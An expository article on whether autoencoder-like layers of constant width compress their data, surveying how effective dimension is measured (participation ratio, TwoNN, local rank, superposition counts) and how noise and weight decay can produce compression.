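# Whether autoencoder-like layers compress their data, and whether compression explains generalisation

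## The claim and the concepts behind it

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its own input. Most textbook examples have a narrow middle layer that forces the network to compress the input. An image of several hundred pixels, for example, might be reduced to thirty numbers before the network rebuilds it. Autoencoders and similar networks may also compress their data when every layer has the same number of neurons, and this compression may help them tell categories apart and perform well on new examples.

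The suggestion that layers of constant width might compress their data comes from the 2019 revision of *How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Rietsch and colleagues, 2018). The researchers had trained 40-layer networks, with 500 neurons in each layer, on unlabelled pictures of handwritten digits. The ten digits still became better separated from one layer to the next for about thirty layers. They wrote that this "may be related to a hidden tendency" of autoencoder-like layers to squeeze data into effectively fewer dimensions while the number of neurons stays formally constant. Such compression could lower the Generalized Discrimination Value (GDV), their score for class separation, which runs from 0 for no separation to about -1 for clear separation.

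They offered this as speculation in a few lines of the discussion and did not measure the dimension of any layer. The GDV cannot replace that measurement, because classes can move apart without the data losing any dimensions.

### Layers, representations and generalisation

A neural network consists of layers of simple units called neurons. In a standard network, each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers from the layer below, adds a constant and applies a fixed non-linear function. The result is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights and constants, which are the network's parameters. The width of a layer is its number of neurons, which the designer fixes before training.

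A layer's representation of an input is the list of activations the layer produces for it. A list of 500 activations is a point in a space with 500 axes, so a dataset becomes a cloud of points. Course notes in MIT's *Representation Learning* define a representation as a function from one such space to another in which later tasks become easier. The new space often has fewer axes, but doesn't have to. In the digit experiment, neurons switched on and off at random, with probabilities that depended on the input. Schilling and colleagues therefore sent each test image through the network 1,000 times and used each neuron's average activation as the image's coordinate on that neuron's axis.

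The digits came from MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images, each represented by 784 numbers. It has 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Researchers keep the test images out of training because a network can fit its training data perfectly and still do badly on other data. Generalisation means performing well on data the network wasn't trained on.

*Greedy Layer-Wise Training of Deep Networks* (Bengio, Lamblin and colleagues, 2007) shows that networks with nearly the same training accuracy can differ in test accuracy. The researchers trained networks with three hidden layers (the layers between input and output) to identify MNIST digits. One network started from random weights. In another, they first trained each layer as a small autoencoder, without labels, and then trained the whole network with labels. Both made almost no errors on the training images, 0.004%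 for the network with the random start and 0% for the other, but their error rates on the test images were 2.4% and 1.4%. Training accuracy can't account for that difference, so the explanation has to lie in what the layers had learned to do with the images, and compression is one candidate.

### Autoencoders without a narrow layer

An autoencoder has an encoder, which turns the input into a representation often called the code, and a decoder, which turns the code into a reconstruction of the input. Training reduces the reconstruction error, which is the difference between the input and its reconstruction. It needs no labels because the input is also the target.

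An autoencoder often has an intermediate layer with fewer units than its input and output. The glossary entry in Lancaster University's *Auto-encoder networks* calls this layer a bottleneck that makes the network form compact internal representations. A slide in the University of Toronto's *A Deep Autoencoder* shows a typical design for 28-by-28 images, in which layers of 1,000, 500 and 250 neurons lead to a code of 30, and the same layers in reverse order lead back to the output. The network therefore has to reconstruct each image from 30 numbers. This compression is built into the architecture, so explaining it doesn't require a hidden tendency to compress.

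A layer at least as wide as its input could simply copy it, which would bring the reconstruction error to zero without changing the data. Bengio and colleagues raised this worry in 2007, but reported that networks whose layers did not shrink generalised well, so the problem did not seem to arise. They guessed that this was due to weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting the weights in small steps, using one or a few examples at a time. Both discourage large weights, and so might lead training to a useful transformation of the input instead of a copy.

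Schilling and colleagues credited this earlier observation, together with a later monograph, Bengio's *Learning Deep Architectures for AI* (2009). The effect is similar, as they said, but the measurements were different. The 2007 experiments counted the errors of complete classifiers after a final round of training with labels, while the GDV experiment examined how the classes were arranged in layers trained without labels. Neither study measured dimension, and the 2007 explanation was about small weights. Small weights may well lead to fewer dimensions, but that needs a separate argument.

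### Deep belief networks

Schilling and colleagues saw the effect in a deep belief network, which is a stack of simpler networks called restricted Boltzmann machines and not an autoencoder in the ordinary sense.

A restricted Boltzmann machine has two layers. The visible units hold the data and the hidden units hold features of the data. Every visible unit connects to every hidden unit, and no unit connects to another in its own layer. In the basic version each unit is either on (1) or off (0). Given the visible values v, hidden unit j switches on with probability

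P(hⱼ = 1 | v) = σ(cⱼ + Σᵢ wᵢⱼvᵢ),

where wᵢⱼ is the weight between visible unit i and hidden unit j, cⱼ is a constant, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability. The same weights also work in the other direction, so the hidden units can produce a set of visible values:

P(vᵢ = 1 | h) = σ(bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼhⱼ).

The usual training method, contrastive divergence, goes up, down and up again. It sets the visible units to a training image, draws values for the hidden units, uses these to draw a reconstruction of the image, and then works out the hidden units' response to the reconstruction. Each weight changes in proportion to

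⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the data − ⟨vᵢhⱼ⟩ for the reconstruction,

where the brackets stand for how often the two units are on together. Once the reconstructions show the same pairings as the data, the weights stop changing on average.

To build the stack, one trains a first machine on the images, then trains a second on the first one's hidden activations, and so on. *Deep belief networks* (Hinton, 2009) describes this procedure, which Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2006. In the network of constant width, only the first step narrows the space, from 784 pixels to 500 neurons, and every later step goes from 500 neurons to 500.

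Schilling and colleagues call deep belief networks "a class of autoencoders". The upward pass does resemble an encoder and the downward pass a decoder, and the network can reconstruct its input. Hinton instead treats the autoencoder as a different building block that can replace the Boltzmann machine in the stack. He notes that a mathematical guarantee about the stacking procedure no longer holds with autoencoders, and that they are less good at ignoring random noise in their training data. Autoencoders are also trained to minimise reconstruction error, whereas Boltzmann machines are trained to make the training data probable under their own model. Contrastive divergence is a rough approximation to this second aim.

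This difference matters for the conjecture because ignoring noise is one way of dropping dimensions, so the two kinds of layer may not compress to the same degree. Much of the later evidence comes from ordinary autoencoders, and it applies to the original experiment only by analogy.

### How width and dimension come apart

A layer might have 100 neurons that all copy one signal, such as the total amount of ink in an image. An image with an ink value of 0.3 is then represented as (0.3, 0.3, …, 0.3), and one with a value of 0.7 as (0.7, 0.7, …, 0.7). The space has 100 axes, but all the points lie on one diagonal line, so one number is enough to locate an image on it. The layer's width is 100, but its effective dimension, the number of dimensions the representation uses, is 1. Later layers receive only the amount of ink, which a single neuron could have passed on.

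Real layers are more complicated. Suppose each of the 100 neurons adds a little random noise. The cloud now extends in all 100 directions, but it is extremely thin in 99 of them. Whether those 99 count depends on the chosen threshold, which is why people speak of an *effective* dimension. Or suppose each neuron responds most strongly to a different amount of ink. The points then lie on a curve that bends through many directions. A method that counts straight directions gives a high dimension, while one that follows the curve still gives 1. Two researchers could therefore apply different thresholds or methods to the same activations and disagree about whether the layer compresses.

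The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them. There is good reason to expect this, because almost every random setting of 784 pixels looks like static, and images of digits fill only a tiny part of the space of possible images. Bengio points to the physical causes behind a picture, such as the position and orientation of an object and the light that falls on it. Turning the object slightly changes many pixels together, because one factor controls them all. As the object turns, its image traces a curve through pixel space, and if the lighting varies too, the curve becomes a surface. These surfaces are usually strongly curved, so averaging two photographs of a cup in different places gives a double exposure rather than a cup halfway between. Bengio adds that the images of a broad category such as "man" form a highly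 convoluted region, which may not be connected.

A network does not need a narrow layer to represent such a surface. Slides from the University of Toronto's *Neural Networks for Machine Learning* show a deep belief network for digits with layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 units. According to the slides, its top two layers should model the "low dimensional manifolds of the digits". The 2,000-unit layer has more than twice as many units as the image has pixels.

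The manifold hypothesis also makes the conjecture harder to test. If the digits already lie near a low-dimensional surface, a layer that copies its input exactly will also have a low-dimensional representation, even though it has compressed nothing. To show compression, one must therefore find that the dimension falls from one layer to the next, or in the same layer during training, not just that it is lower than the number of neurons.

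### Three claims in one

The argument that constant width leads to good performance on new data has three steps, and each can fail even if the other two hold.

*Layers compress.* This claim requires training to lower the effective dimension when the architecture does not. *Implicit Rank-Minimizing Autoencoder* (Jing, Zbontar and Le Cun, 2020) shows that this can happen by design, since adding extra linear layers between encoder and decoder led the network to learn codes of low effective dimension. It is still unclear whether ordinary layers do this without such help. The original experiment gives only an indirect hint. Schilling and colleagues also trained networks whose layers shrank steadily from 500 neurons to 110, and over the first thirty layers the classes separated almost exactly as well as at constant width. The spare neurons may have been unused anyway, as the conjecture predicts,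 or 110 neurons may be plenty for handwritten digits and neither network was compressing much.

*Compression separates classes.* Reducing the number of dimensions can help only if the discarded ones mattered little for telling the classes apart. The layer that copies the amount of ink compresses about as much as a layer can, but it would mix up fours, sevens and nines. Another layer, also of effective dimension 1, could separate all ten digits by placing each at its own spot along a line. Training without labels does not directly favour this second layer, unless the differences between digits happen to be among the main ways in which the images vary. In the constant-width network, separation got slightly worse after about layer 30. Schilling and colleagues suspected that the network, which was trained without class labels, had started to merge the classes again. If so, compression may improve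 separation up to a point and then harm it. *Classification at the Accuracy Limit* (2022), a later study that used the same score, found slightly better separation in successive layers of an autoencoder, but those layers narrowed by design, so the result does not show what happens at constant width.

*Compression explains generalisation.* The 2019 passage goes only as far as the GDV and does not make this claim. The link to generalisation comes from an assumption in the 2018 version of the paper that labelling unknown test data becomes trivial if the data fall into distinct clusters, one for each class. This is true if new images land in the right clusters, but a network could compress its training images into tight, well-separated groups and still fail to generalise because it scatters the new ones. Even if compression and good generalisation regularly occur together, one need not cause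 the other, since the small weights that Bengio and colleagues had in mind could produce both. To show that compression explains generalisation, an experiment would have to change the dimension, keep the rest of the training the same, and test whether the test error changes as a result.

### Compressing data and compressing a network

In this field, "compression" also commonly means removing a network's weights or storing them with fewer digits, so that the model takes up less memory. Schilling, Maier and colleagues (2021) use the word in this sense in *Quantifying the separability of data classes in neural networks*, when they list "network compression" among the possible uses of the GDV. The conjecture is about the activations that a network produces, not the size of its parameters.

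A layer whose representations have few dimensions sometimes also has a short description, but neither property implies the other. They occur together in the layer that copies one signal a hundred times, where an engineer could delete 99 neurons and rescale the connections from the remaining one. A layer that passes on its input unchanged has a short description but preserves every dimension of the data. A linear layer with thousands of random weights is very hard to describe briefly, but if its input data lie along a straight line, its outputs will too (or they will collapse to a point). Some mathematical guarantees about generalisation apply to networks with a short description but do not automatically apply to networks whose representations have few dimensions.

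## How the effective dimension of a layer is measured

To measure a layer's effective dimension, researchers pass a set of inputs through the network and record the layer's activations in a table, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron. Most measures use only this table but calculate dimension from it in different ways, so a claim that a layer compresses its data means little unless it names the measure.

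### Counting straight directions

One approach is to find the directions in which the cloud of points spreads. The researcher subtracts each neuron's average from its activations and calculates the covariance matrix, which measures how strongly each pair of neurons varies together. The eigenvectors of this matrix, also called principal components, are perpendicular directions through the cloud. Each has an eigenvalue λ, the variance of the data along that direction. A layer of 100 neurons has 100 eigenvalues. If only three are above zero, all the points lie in a flat three-dimensional slice of the space.

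In practice noise keeps almost every eigenvalue slightly above zero, so simply counting them would give the width of the layer. The participation ratio is a softer count, in which small eigenvalues matter little:

PR = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ².

If D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the participation ratio is D. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) point out in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* that one additional tiny eigenvalue raises the strict count of dimensions by one but hardly changes the participation ratio.

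Suppose a layer of 100 neurons has eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1, and 97 more of 0.01 each. The eigenvalues add up to 16.97 and their squares to about 126.01, so the participation ratio is 16.97² / 126.01, or about 2.3.

The entropy-based effective rank starts from the share of the variance in each direction, pᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ, and takes the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

effective rank = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

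This also equals D when D eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, but it gives faint directions more weight. In the example it is about 3.5. The 97 faint directions hold less than 6% of the variance but account for a third of the entropy. The shares can also be calculated from the singular values of the centred table of activations, which are proportional to the square roots of the eigenvalues. The same layer then has an effective rank of about 46, so it's important to check which version a paper uses.

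A third option is to count how many principal components, taken from the largest down, are needed to reach a set share of the variance. This is the smallest k for which

λ₁ + … + λₖ ≥ s · Σᵢ λᵢ,

where s is the chosen share. The example layer needs 3 components for 90% of the variance, 16 for 95% and 84 for 99%. Shenk, Richter and colleagues (2019), in *Spectral Analysis of Latent Representations*, use 99% and divide the count by the width, which gives a score they call layer saturation (0.84 in the example). In their autoencoders, wider bottleneck layers used more components but had lower saturation. Whether a wider layer compressed more or less thus depended on whether one divided by the width. This ambiguity disappears when all the layers have the same width, as in the original digit experiment.

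### Following a curved surface

Measures based on eigenvalues count every straight direction that a curved surface bends into. Other methods estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbouring points. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) introduced one called TwoNN, which uses only the distances from each point to its nearest neighbour, r₁, and its second nearest, r₂.

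Imagine a ball around a point that just reaches the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour lies somewhere inside it. If the points are evenly dense there, the chance that the nearest neighbour lies within half the radius is 1/2 on a line, 1/4 on a surface and (1/2)ᵈ in d dimensions. More generally, the chance that r₂/r₁ is greater than some number μ is μ⁻ᵈ. The average of ln(r₂/r₁) is then 1/d, which gives the estimate

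d = N / Σᵢ ln(r₂ᵢ / r₁ᵢ)

for N points. The density itself cancels out and only has to be roughly constant as far as the second neighbour.

Denti, Doimo and colleagues (2021), in *Distributional Results for Model-Based Intrinsic Dimension Estimators*, derive this formula and show that replacing N with N − 1 removes a small bias. Facco and colleagues originally fitted a straight line to the sorted ratios and left out the largest 10%, because a few stray points can distort the fit. On a 20-dimensional cloud with many outliers, their estimate was about 6 with all the ratios and 22 without the largest ones.

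The formula fails if the points are evenly spaced, because r₁ and r₂ are then equal and the logarithms are zero. In *IdEst*, Mordacq, Kalogeiton and Oudot (2026) placed up to 200 evenly spaced points along a helix, which has one dimension, and the TwoNN estimate grew towards infinity. This matters because some methods of training without labels deliberately spread representations evenly. Mordacq and colleagues instead use the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of links that joins all the points into one network. Adding points to a curve hardly changes the total length of the links, while on a surface the length grows with the square root of the number of points, n. In d dimensions it grows as n^((d−1)/d), so measuring the length for increasingly large samples gives an estimate of d. On the helix, this method gave the correct dimension of 1.

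### Measuring the map instead of the data

Patel and Shwartz Ziv (2024), in *Learning to Compress*, use a measure called local rank, which depends on the network's response to small changes in its input. The Jacobian J(x) is a table of derivatives. Each entry gives the rate at which one neuron's value, before the non-linear function, changes with one of the input numbers. The singular values of the Jacobian are the factors by which the layer stretches or shrinks small steps in different directions. The local rank at x is the number of singular values above a threshold ε, which Patel and Shwartz Ziv average over the data:

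LR = average over x of the number of singular values of J(x) greater than ε.

A layer whose neurons all copy the total amount of ink in an image has a local rank of 1, because its output changes only when that total changes. A layer that passes on all 784 pixels unchanged has a local rank of 784 if ε is below 1. The Jacobian also covers changes that would turn a digit into static, so local rank describes how many independent small changes to the input can affect the layer's output, whether or not the data contain them.

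### Why the measures disagree

Take a layer of 100 neurons whose activations all depend on one number t, drawn at random between 0 and 2π:

(cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, …, cos 50t, sin 50t).

Each neuron has a variance of 1/2 and no two neurons are correlated, so all 100 eigenvalues are 1/2. The participation ratio is therefore (100 × 1/2)² / (100 × 1/4) = 100, which equals the layer's full width. But t alone determines every activation, so the points lie on a closed curve and the intrinsic dimension is 1.

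With a few thousand random values of t, TwoNN would estimate a dimension close to 1. It needs that many because the curve is about 1,300 units long and winds around a sphere of radius 7. With only 100 points, the average gap along the curve would be 13 units, almost the full width of the sphere, and a point's nearest neighbours would give little information about the curve.

The intrinsic dimension can also be larger than the participation ratio. Suppose the layer with eigenvalues of 10, 5 and 1, plus 97 eigenvalues of 0.01, produces a Gaussian (bell-shaped) cloud. Locating a point exactly then takes 100 coordinates, even though the data vary little along most of them, so the intrinsic dimension is 100 while the participation ratio is 2.3. Because either measure can be the larger one, neither is an upper or lower bound on the other.

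| Measure | What it describes | Gaussian cloud (10, 5, 1, 97 × 0.01) | Closed curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation ratio | How many straight directions hold most of the variance | 2.3 | 100 |
| Effective rank (from eigenvalues) | The same, with more weight on faint directions | 3.5 | 100 |
| Components for 99% of variance | How narrow a linear bottleneck could be and still keep 99% | 84 | 99 |
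| Intrinsic dimension | How many coordinates locate a point on the surface | 100 | 1 |
| Local rank | How many kinds of small input change affect the layer | Depends on the network | 1, if t is the input |

Schilling and colleagues wrote of "effectively fewer dimensions" without choosing among these meanings, and the choice affects what compression would achieve. A layer could unwind the closed curve into a plain circle, which would lower the participation ratio from 100 to 2 and leave the intrinsic dimension at 1. The circle might be easier for later layers to process, but no information would be lost. If a layer instead merged images that differ only in lighting, it would lower the intrinsic dimension and lose information. Either process could lower the participation ratio, so distinguishing them requires a second measure.

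### Too few samples and too much noise

With too few inputs, the participation ratio comes out too low. Chun and colleagues show that for P inputs and Q recorded neurons, roughly,

1 / PR(measured) ≈ 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / PR(true).

The Q term matters in brain recordings, which capture only some of the neurons. In an artificial network, researchers can record every neuron, so only the number of inputs matters. A layer with a true participation ratio of 100 would have a measured ratio of about 50 with 100 images and about 91 with 1,000. If a researcher used fewer images for later layers, those layers would seem to compress the data even if they left it unchanged.

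When this problem is present, the participation ratio keeps rising as one adds inputs. Chun and colleagues trace the bias to terms in the calculation that pair an input or a neuron with itself, and their corrected version leaves those terms out of the average. They tested it on the language model Llama 3 with a tenth of the 483 sentences available in each language. The ordinary participation ratio was far too low, though it still showed the overall pattern across layers.

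A shortage of samples distorts TwoNN's estimates more when the dimension is high. A point's second-nearest neighbour is typically twice as far away as its nearest in one dimension, but only 7% farther in ten dimensions and 0.7% farther in a hundred. The number of points needed to fill a space evenly also grows exponentially with its dimension. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) tested TwoNN and a close relative on surfaces of known dimension and found that both underestimated it, by more as the true dimension rose.

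Noise instead makes TwoNN overestimate the dimension. Denti and colleagues placed 5,000 points on a one-dimensional spiral in three-dimensional space and added a little noise to each coordinate. TwoNN gave a dimension of 2.99, because the nearest neighbours were so close that the noise determined their distances. They suggest comparing more distant neighbours, such as the 20th and the 40th, whose distances depend less on the noise. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) reports a larger error on noisy spheres in 32-dimensional space. With 500 samples, TwoNN gave 18.7 for a sphere of dimension 1, and the researchers drew no conclusions from their dimension measurements.

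Schilling and colleagues' digit experiment would also have some noise of this kind, because averaging 1,000 random passes leaves an error of up to about 0.016 for each neuron. Across 500 neurons, this could put two measurements of the same image about 0.5 apart. If different images of a digit are about that close together in a layer, TwoNN would partly measure the neurons' randomness.

### Dimension depends on scale

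More data does not solve the noise problem, because noise matters more as neighbours get closer together. Recanatesi, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dimensionality compression and expansion in Deep Neural Networks*, compare this to a sheet of paper, which has three dimensions at the scale of its molecules but two for someone writing on it, even if it is rolled up. They therefore use two estimators, one for the smallest distances and another for typical distances along the surface.

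Facco and colleagues look for the relevant scale by repeating the measurement on smaller and smaller random samples, in which neighbours are farther apart. If the estimate stays the same over a range of sample sizes, they take it as the dimension. For 1,032 handwritten 2s from MNIST, the estimate levelled off at 13.4 with samples of 300 to 500 images. Using all the images would have given a higher estimate because of noise.

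Schulte and Rügamer make a more fundamental objection to TwoNN and similar estimators. Almost all common network layers are Lipschitz maps, which means they can stretch the distance between any two points by at most a fixed factor. Such a map cannot turn a curve into a surface, so the true intrinsic dimension can fall from one layer to the next but cannot rise. Yet almost all published measurements show a rise in the early layers. Schulte and Rügamer conclude that the estimates do not follow the true dimension even in relative terms, so a rise or fall in the estimates need not reflect a change in the true dimension.

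However, the theorem applies to infinitely small distances, and real samples never reach that scale. A layer could stretch a direction in which the data barely vary until it affects the distances between neighbours, much as thickening a sheet of paper would make its third dimension easier to notice. The estimate would then rise although the true dimension stayed the same, and the rise would reflect a real change at the scale of those distances. Facco and colleagues aim to describe the data at such a scale. They consider the dimension at infinitely small distances irrelevant in practice because it includes every tiny variation in the data. Comparing layers is still difficult, because each layer can change the distances and therefore the scale at which the estimator works.

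### Rescaled neurons and mixed classes

The participation ratio also depends on the scale of each neuron's activity. In a network of rectified linear units (neurons that output their summed input if it is positive and zero otherwise), multiplying a neuron's activation by 10 and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 doesn't change what the network computes. But it can change the participation ratio. If 100 uncorrelated neurons have equal variance, their participation ratio is 100, and multiplying one neuron's activation by 10 lowers the ratio to 3.9.

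*Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) lists properties that a sensible measure should have. Rotating, shifting or evenly enlarging the cloud of activations should not change the measured dimension, but the list does not cover rescaling a single neuron. One can give every neuron the same variance before measuring, but this makes the slight noise of a nearly silent neuron as large as the other neurons' signals. If this step changes whether a layer appears to compress its data, the result depends on how each neuron is scaled. The problem is smaller in a Boltzmann machine, where averaged activations always lie between 0 and 1.

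The measured dimension also depends on whether the classes are measured together or one at a time. Suppose a layer has pulled ten classes into ten tight, equally spaced clusters, as can happen late in the training of a classifier. The participation ratio of the whole dataset is then about 9, because ten equally spaced points span nine directions. Within a class it could still be 100 if the remaining noise spreads evenly over 100 neurons, because the participation ratio does not depend on the overall scale of the noise. Even on the whole dataset, TwoNN would mostly measure the dimension within classes, because a point's two nearest neighbours would usually belong to its own class.

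Recanatesi and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of each class and averaged the results. Yadav (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Representation Geometry and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, calculated the participation ratio of 2,000 images from all classes together. For ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, this means about two images per class, too few to measure any class separately. Both papers use the term compression, but their numbers measure different things and can't be compared directly.

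### Few dimensions can hold many features

A layer can represent more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a property of the input, such as the presence of a loop in a digit, that the layer represents as a direction. Two neurons allow only two perpendicular directions, but they can represent five features if the features' directions point to the corners of a regular pentagon. The network reads a feature by computing how far the activation extends in that feature's direction. If only the first feature is on, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for that feature, 0.31 for each of its two neighbours and −0.81 for each of the other two. Subtracting 0.31 from every reading and then setting negative values to zero leaves only the first feature.

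This arrangement is called superposition, and it works only if few features are on at once. If the first and third features are both on, each cancels most of the other's reading. After the subtraction both readings vanish, and the second feature, which lies between them, seems to be on. *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders* (Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner, 2026) traces the idea to a 2022 paper by Elhage and colleagues, who observed superposition in a small autoencoder. It also proves upper and lower limits on the reconstruction error of such networks, and these limits are close together when features are rarely on.

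A layer's effective dimension may fall because the layer drops features that do not matter, but it may also fall because the layer keeps all its features and packs them more closely in superposition. We cannot tell which happened from the eigenvalues, because a layer of N neurons has at most N non-zero eigenvalues, however many features it holds.

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, try to count the features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a separate network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations x from a larger set of units z, with as little total activity in those units as possible. Its training minimises

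‖x − x′‖² + α Σᵢ |zᵢ|,

where x′ is the reconstruction and α sets the penalty on activity. Ideally each unit then stands for one feature. Bereska and colleagues calculate each unit's share pᵢ of the total activity over many inputs and take F = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ) as the effective number of features. This is the formula for effective rank, applied to features instead of directions. Dividing F by the number of neurons gives their measure of superposition, and a value above 1 means that the layer holds more effective features than it has neurons.

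They first tested the method on 100 small networks that passed 20 known features through 5 neurons. The results correlated at 0.94 with values calculated directly from the networks' weights. They then tested networks that reverse or sort short sequences, where many features are active at once and superposition should fail. These networks used about 12 and 10 effective features, respectively. When they were compressed to fewer dimensions than that, performance collapsed and no superposition appeared.

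In one layer of the small language model Pythia-70M, by contrast, about 21,000 units of the sparse autoencoder were active. Bereska and colleagues give the effective number of features as 5,600 in their text but 10,000 in a figure, or roughly 11 or 20 per neuron. By either estimate, the layer held many more features than any measure based on eigenvalues could show.

The exact numbers are less reliable than the comparison with the width. When the penalty on activity was weak, larger sparse autoencoders kept finding more features because they split one feature into several. A stronger penalty made the count level off, but Bereska and colleagues still recommend comparing only layers measured with the same settings. The method also assumes that each feature is a straight direction, but some language models represent certain ideas about time as circles. A circle takes up two directions but has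 an intrinsic dimension of 1, and a sparse autoencoder might divide it among many units.

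## How autoencoders compress without a narrow layer

An autoencoder whose layers are all as wide as its input can reconstruct the input perfectly by copying it. If the autoencoder is linear, its encoder can also multiply the input by any invertible matrix A, because a decoder that multiplies by A⁻¹ recovers the input exactly. Copying leaves the participation ratio unchanged, but a matrix that stretches one direction much more than the others can bring it close to 1. The reconstruction error is zero in both cases, so minimising it doesn't favour either representation.

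If wide autoencoders compress, something in their training other than a narrow layer must be responsible. The possible causes are noise, penalties on large weights or on sensitivity to the input, the way gradient descent acts on several layers at once, and, in deep belief networks, neurons that switch on and off at random.

### Noise in the input

A denoising autoencoder receives an input with random noise added and learns to reproduce the clean version. Pretorius, Kroon and Kamper (2018), in *Learning Dynamics of Linear Denoising Autoencoders*, worked out what the linear version learns. The calculation treats each principal component of the data separately. Let v be the variance of the data along one component and s the variance of the noise. The network multiplies the noisy input by a factor w, and its average squared error along this component is

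(1 − w)²v + w²s.

The first term is the signal that the network loses, and the second is the noise that it lets through. Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the best factor:

w = v / (v + s).

If the data vary much more than the noise, w is close to 1 and the component passes almost unchanged. If they vary much less, w is close to 0.

If data has 100 dimensions, ten with variance 1 and ninety with variance 0.1, and the noise has variance 0.1, a denoiser of width 100 multiplies the ten strong directions by 0.91 and the ninety weak ones by 0.5. Each variance is multiplied by the square of its factor. A second denoiser of the same width, trained on the first one's output with the same amount of noise, multiplies the strong directions by 0.89 and the weak ones by 0.2.

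| | Variance of the 10 strong directions | Variance of the 90 weak directions | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0.1 | 33 |
| After one denoiser | 0.83 | 0.025 | 16 |
| After two denoisers | 0.66 | 0.001 | 10 |

The participation ratio falls by more than two thirds although the width never changes. The intrinsic dimension stays at 100 because no factor is exactly zero, so a later layer could in principle stretch the weak directions again.

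Stacking more denoisers eventually does harm because, with noise of a fixed size, they also shrink the strong directions. After seven denoisers, these directions keep only 2% of their original variance. The participation ratio would still be 10, since it does not depend on overall scale.

The table treats the encoder and decoder together as one layer, but the conjecture is about the hidden layer between them. The formula fixes only the product of the encoder's and decoder's factors. If the decoder did all the shrinking, the hidden layer would keep a participation ratio of 33. Pretorius and colleagues show that training preserves the difference between the squares of the two factors, so if both start small, each ends up close to the square root of w. The first hidden layer in the example then has a participation ratio of 22, and a second one trained on it has 14. So the hidden layers compress,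 but more slowly than the table suggests.

The predictions agreed well with linear autoencoders trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Autoencoders with rectified linear units showed a similar shrinkage, though Pretorius and colleagues trained each of these only once. Their hidden layers had 256 or 512 neurons, fewer than the number of pixel values in each image. But the researchers compared each denoiser with an ordinary autoencoder, so the width does not explain the additional shrinkage.

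The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (Buchanan, Pai and colleagues, 2026) builds a general theory on this connection between removing noise and compressing. It interprets the layers of a deep network as successive steps of an algorithm that shortens the description of the data. Compression is the stated objective in that theory, whereas the 2019 conjecture is that compression happens even when it is not an explicit objective.

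### Penalties on weights and on sensitivity

In 2007 Bengio and colleagues suspected that weight decay kept their wide autoencoders from simply copying. The linear theory makes this guess precise. Suppose training minimises half the average squared error plus γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights. The best factor for a component of variance v is then

w = 1 − γ/v if v is greater than γ, and 0 otherwise.

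With γ = 0.1, a single autoencoder removes all ninety weak directions in the example. This lowers the participation ratio to 10 and the intrinsic dimension from 100 to 10.

Weight decay also determines how the encoder and decoder share the shrinking. *Loss Landscapes of Regularized Linear Autoencoders* (2019) shows that their weight matrices are transposes of each other wherever the gradient is zero. According to *Regularized linear autoencoders recover the principal components, eventually* (2020), the encoder multiplies each component it keeps by the square root of 1 − γ/v. Weight decay therefore reduces the hidden-layer variance of each of these components by the same amount, from v to v − γ. This supplies the missing argument that small weights lead to fewer dimensions, at least for linear networks.

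It is harder to get non-linear networks to compress their data. In *Autoencoders for discovering manifold dimension and coordinates in data*, Zeng, Pérez De Jesús and colleagues (2023) placed random data in a flat five-dimensional subspace of a 20-dimensional space. A linear encoder would have used at most five dimensions for these data, but the standard deep autoencoder used essentially every dimension of its code, judging by the singular values of the code's covariance matrix. Its non-linear layers must have bent the flat data into the additional directions, which raised the linear dimension but not the intrinsic one. Adding weight decay alone was not enough to flatten the data again.

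A more recent argument has the same problem. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) points out that, with weight decay, training settles where all layers have the same total squared weight, so a wide layer has no more weight to spread over its extra directions than a narrow one. It concludes that ordinary networks tend towards weight matrices of low effective rank even without a bottleneck. However, a low-rank weight matrix limits only the sums that the neurons receive. The non-linear function is applied afterwards and can bend the data into more directions, as it did in the experiment by Zeng and colleagues.

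A contractive autoencoder penalises sensitivity to the input instead of large weights. Its training minimises the reconstruction error plus

α Σᵢ σᵢ(x)²,

averaged over the training inputs x, where the σᵢ(x) are the singular values of the encoder's Jacobian. *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (2012) writes the sum as the squared Frobenius norm, which is the same quantity. If two training images differ by a small step, the code has to change as well, or the decoder could not tell them apart. A step that turns a digit into static never occurs in the data, so the encoder can stop responding to it without any increase in reconstruction error. The penalty therefore shrinks the singular values for such steps most, and the local rank falls.

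This network's decoder reuses the encoder's weights. This matters because, with separate weights, the encoder could divide its output by 1,000 and the decoder could multiply it by 1,000 again, reducing the penalty a millionfold without removing any dimension.

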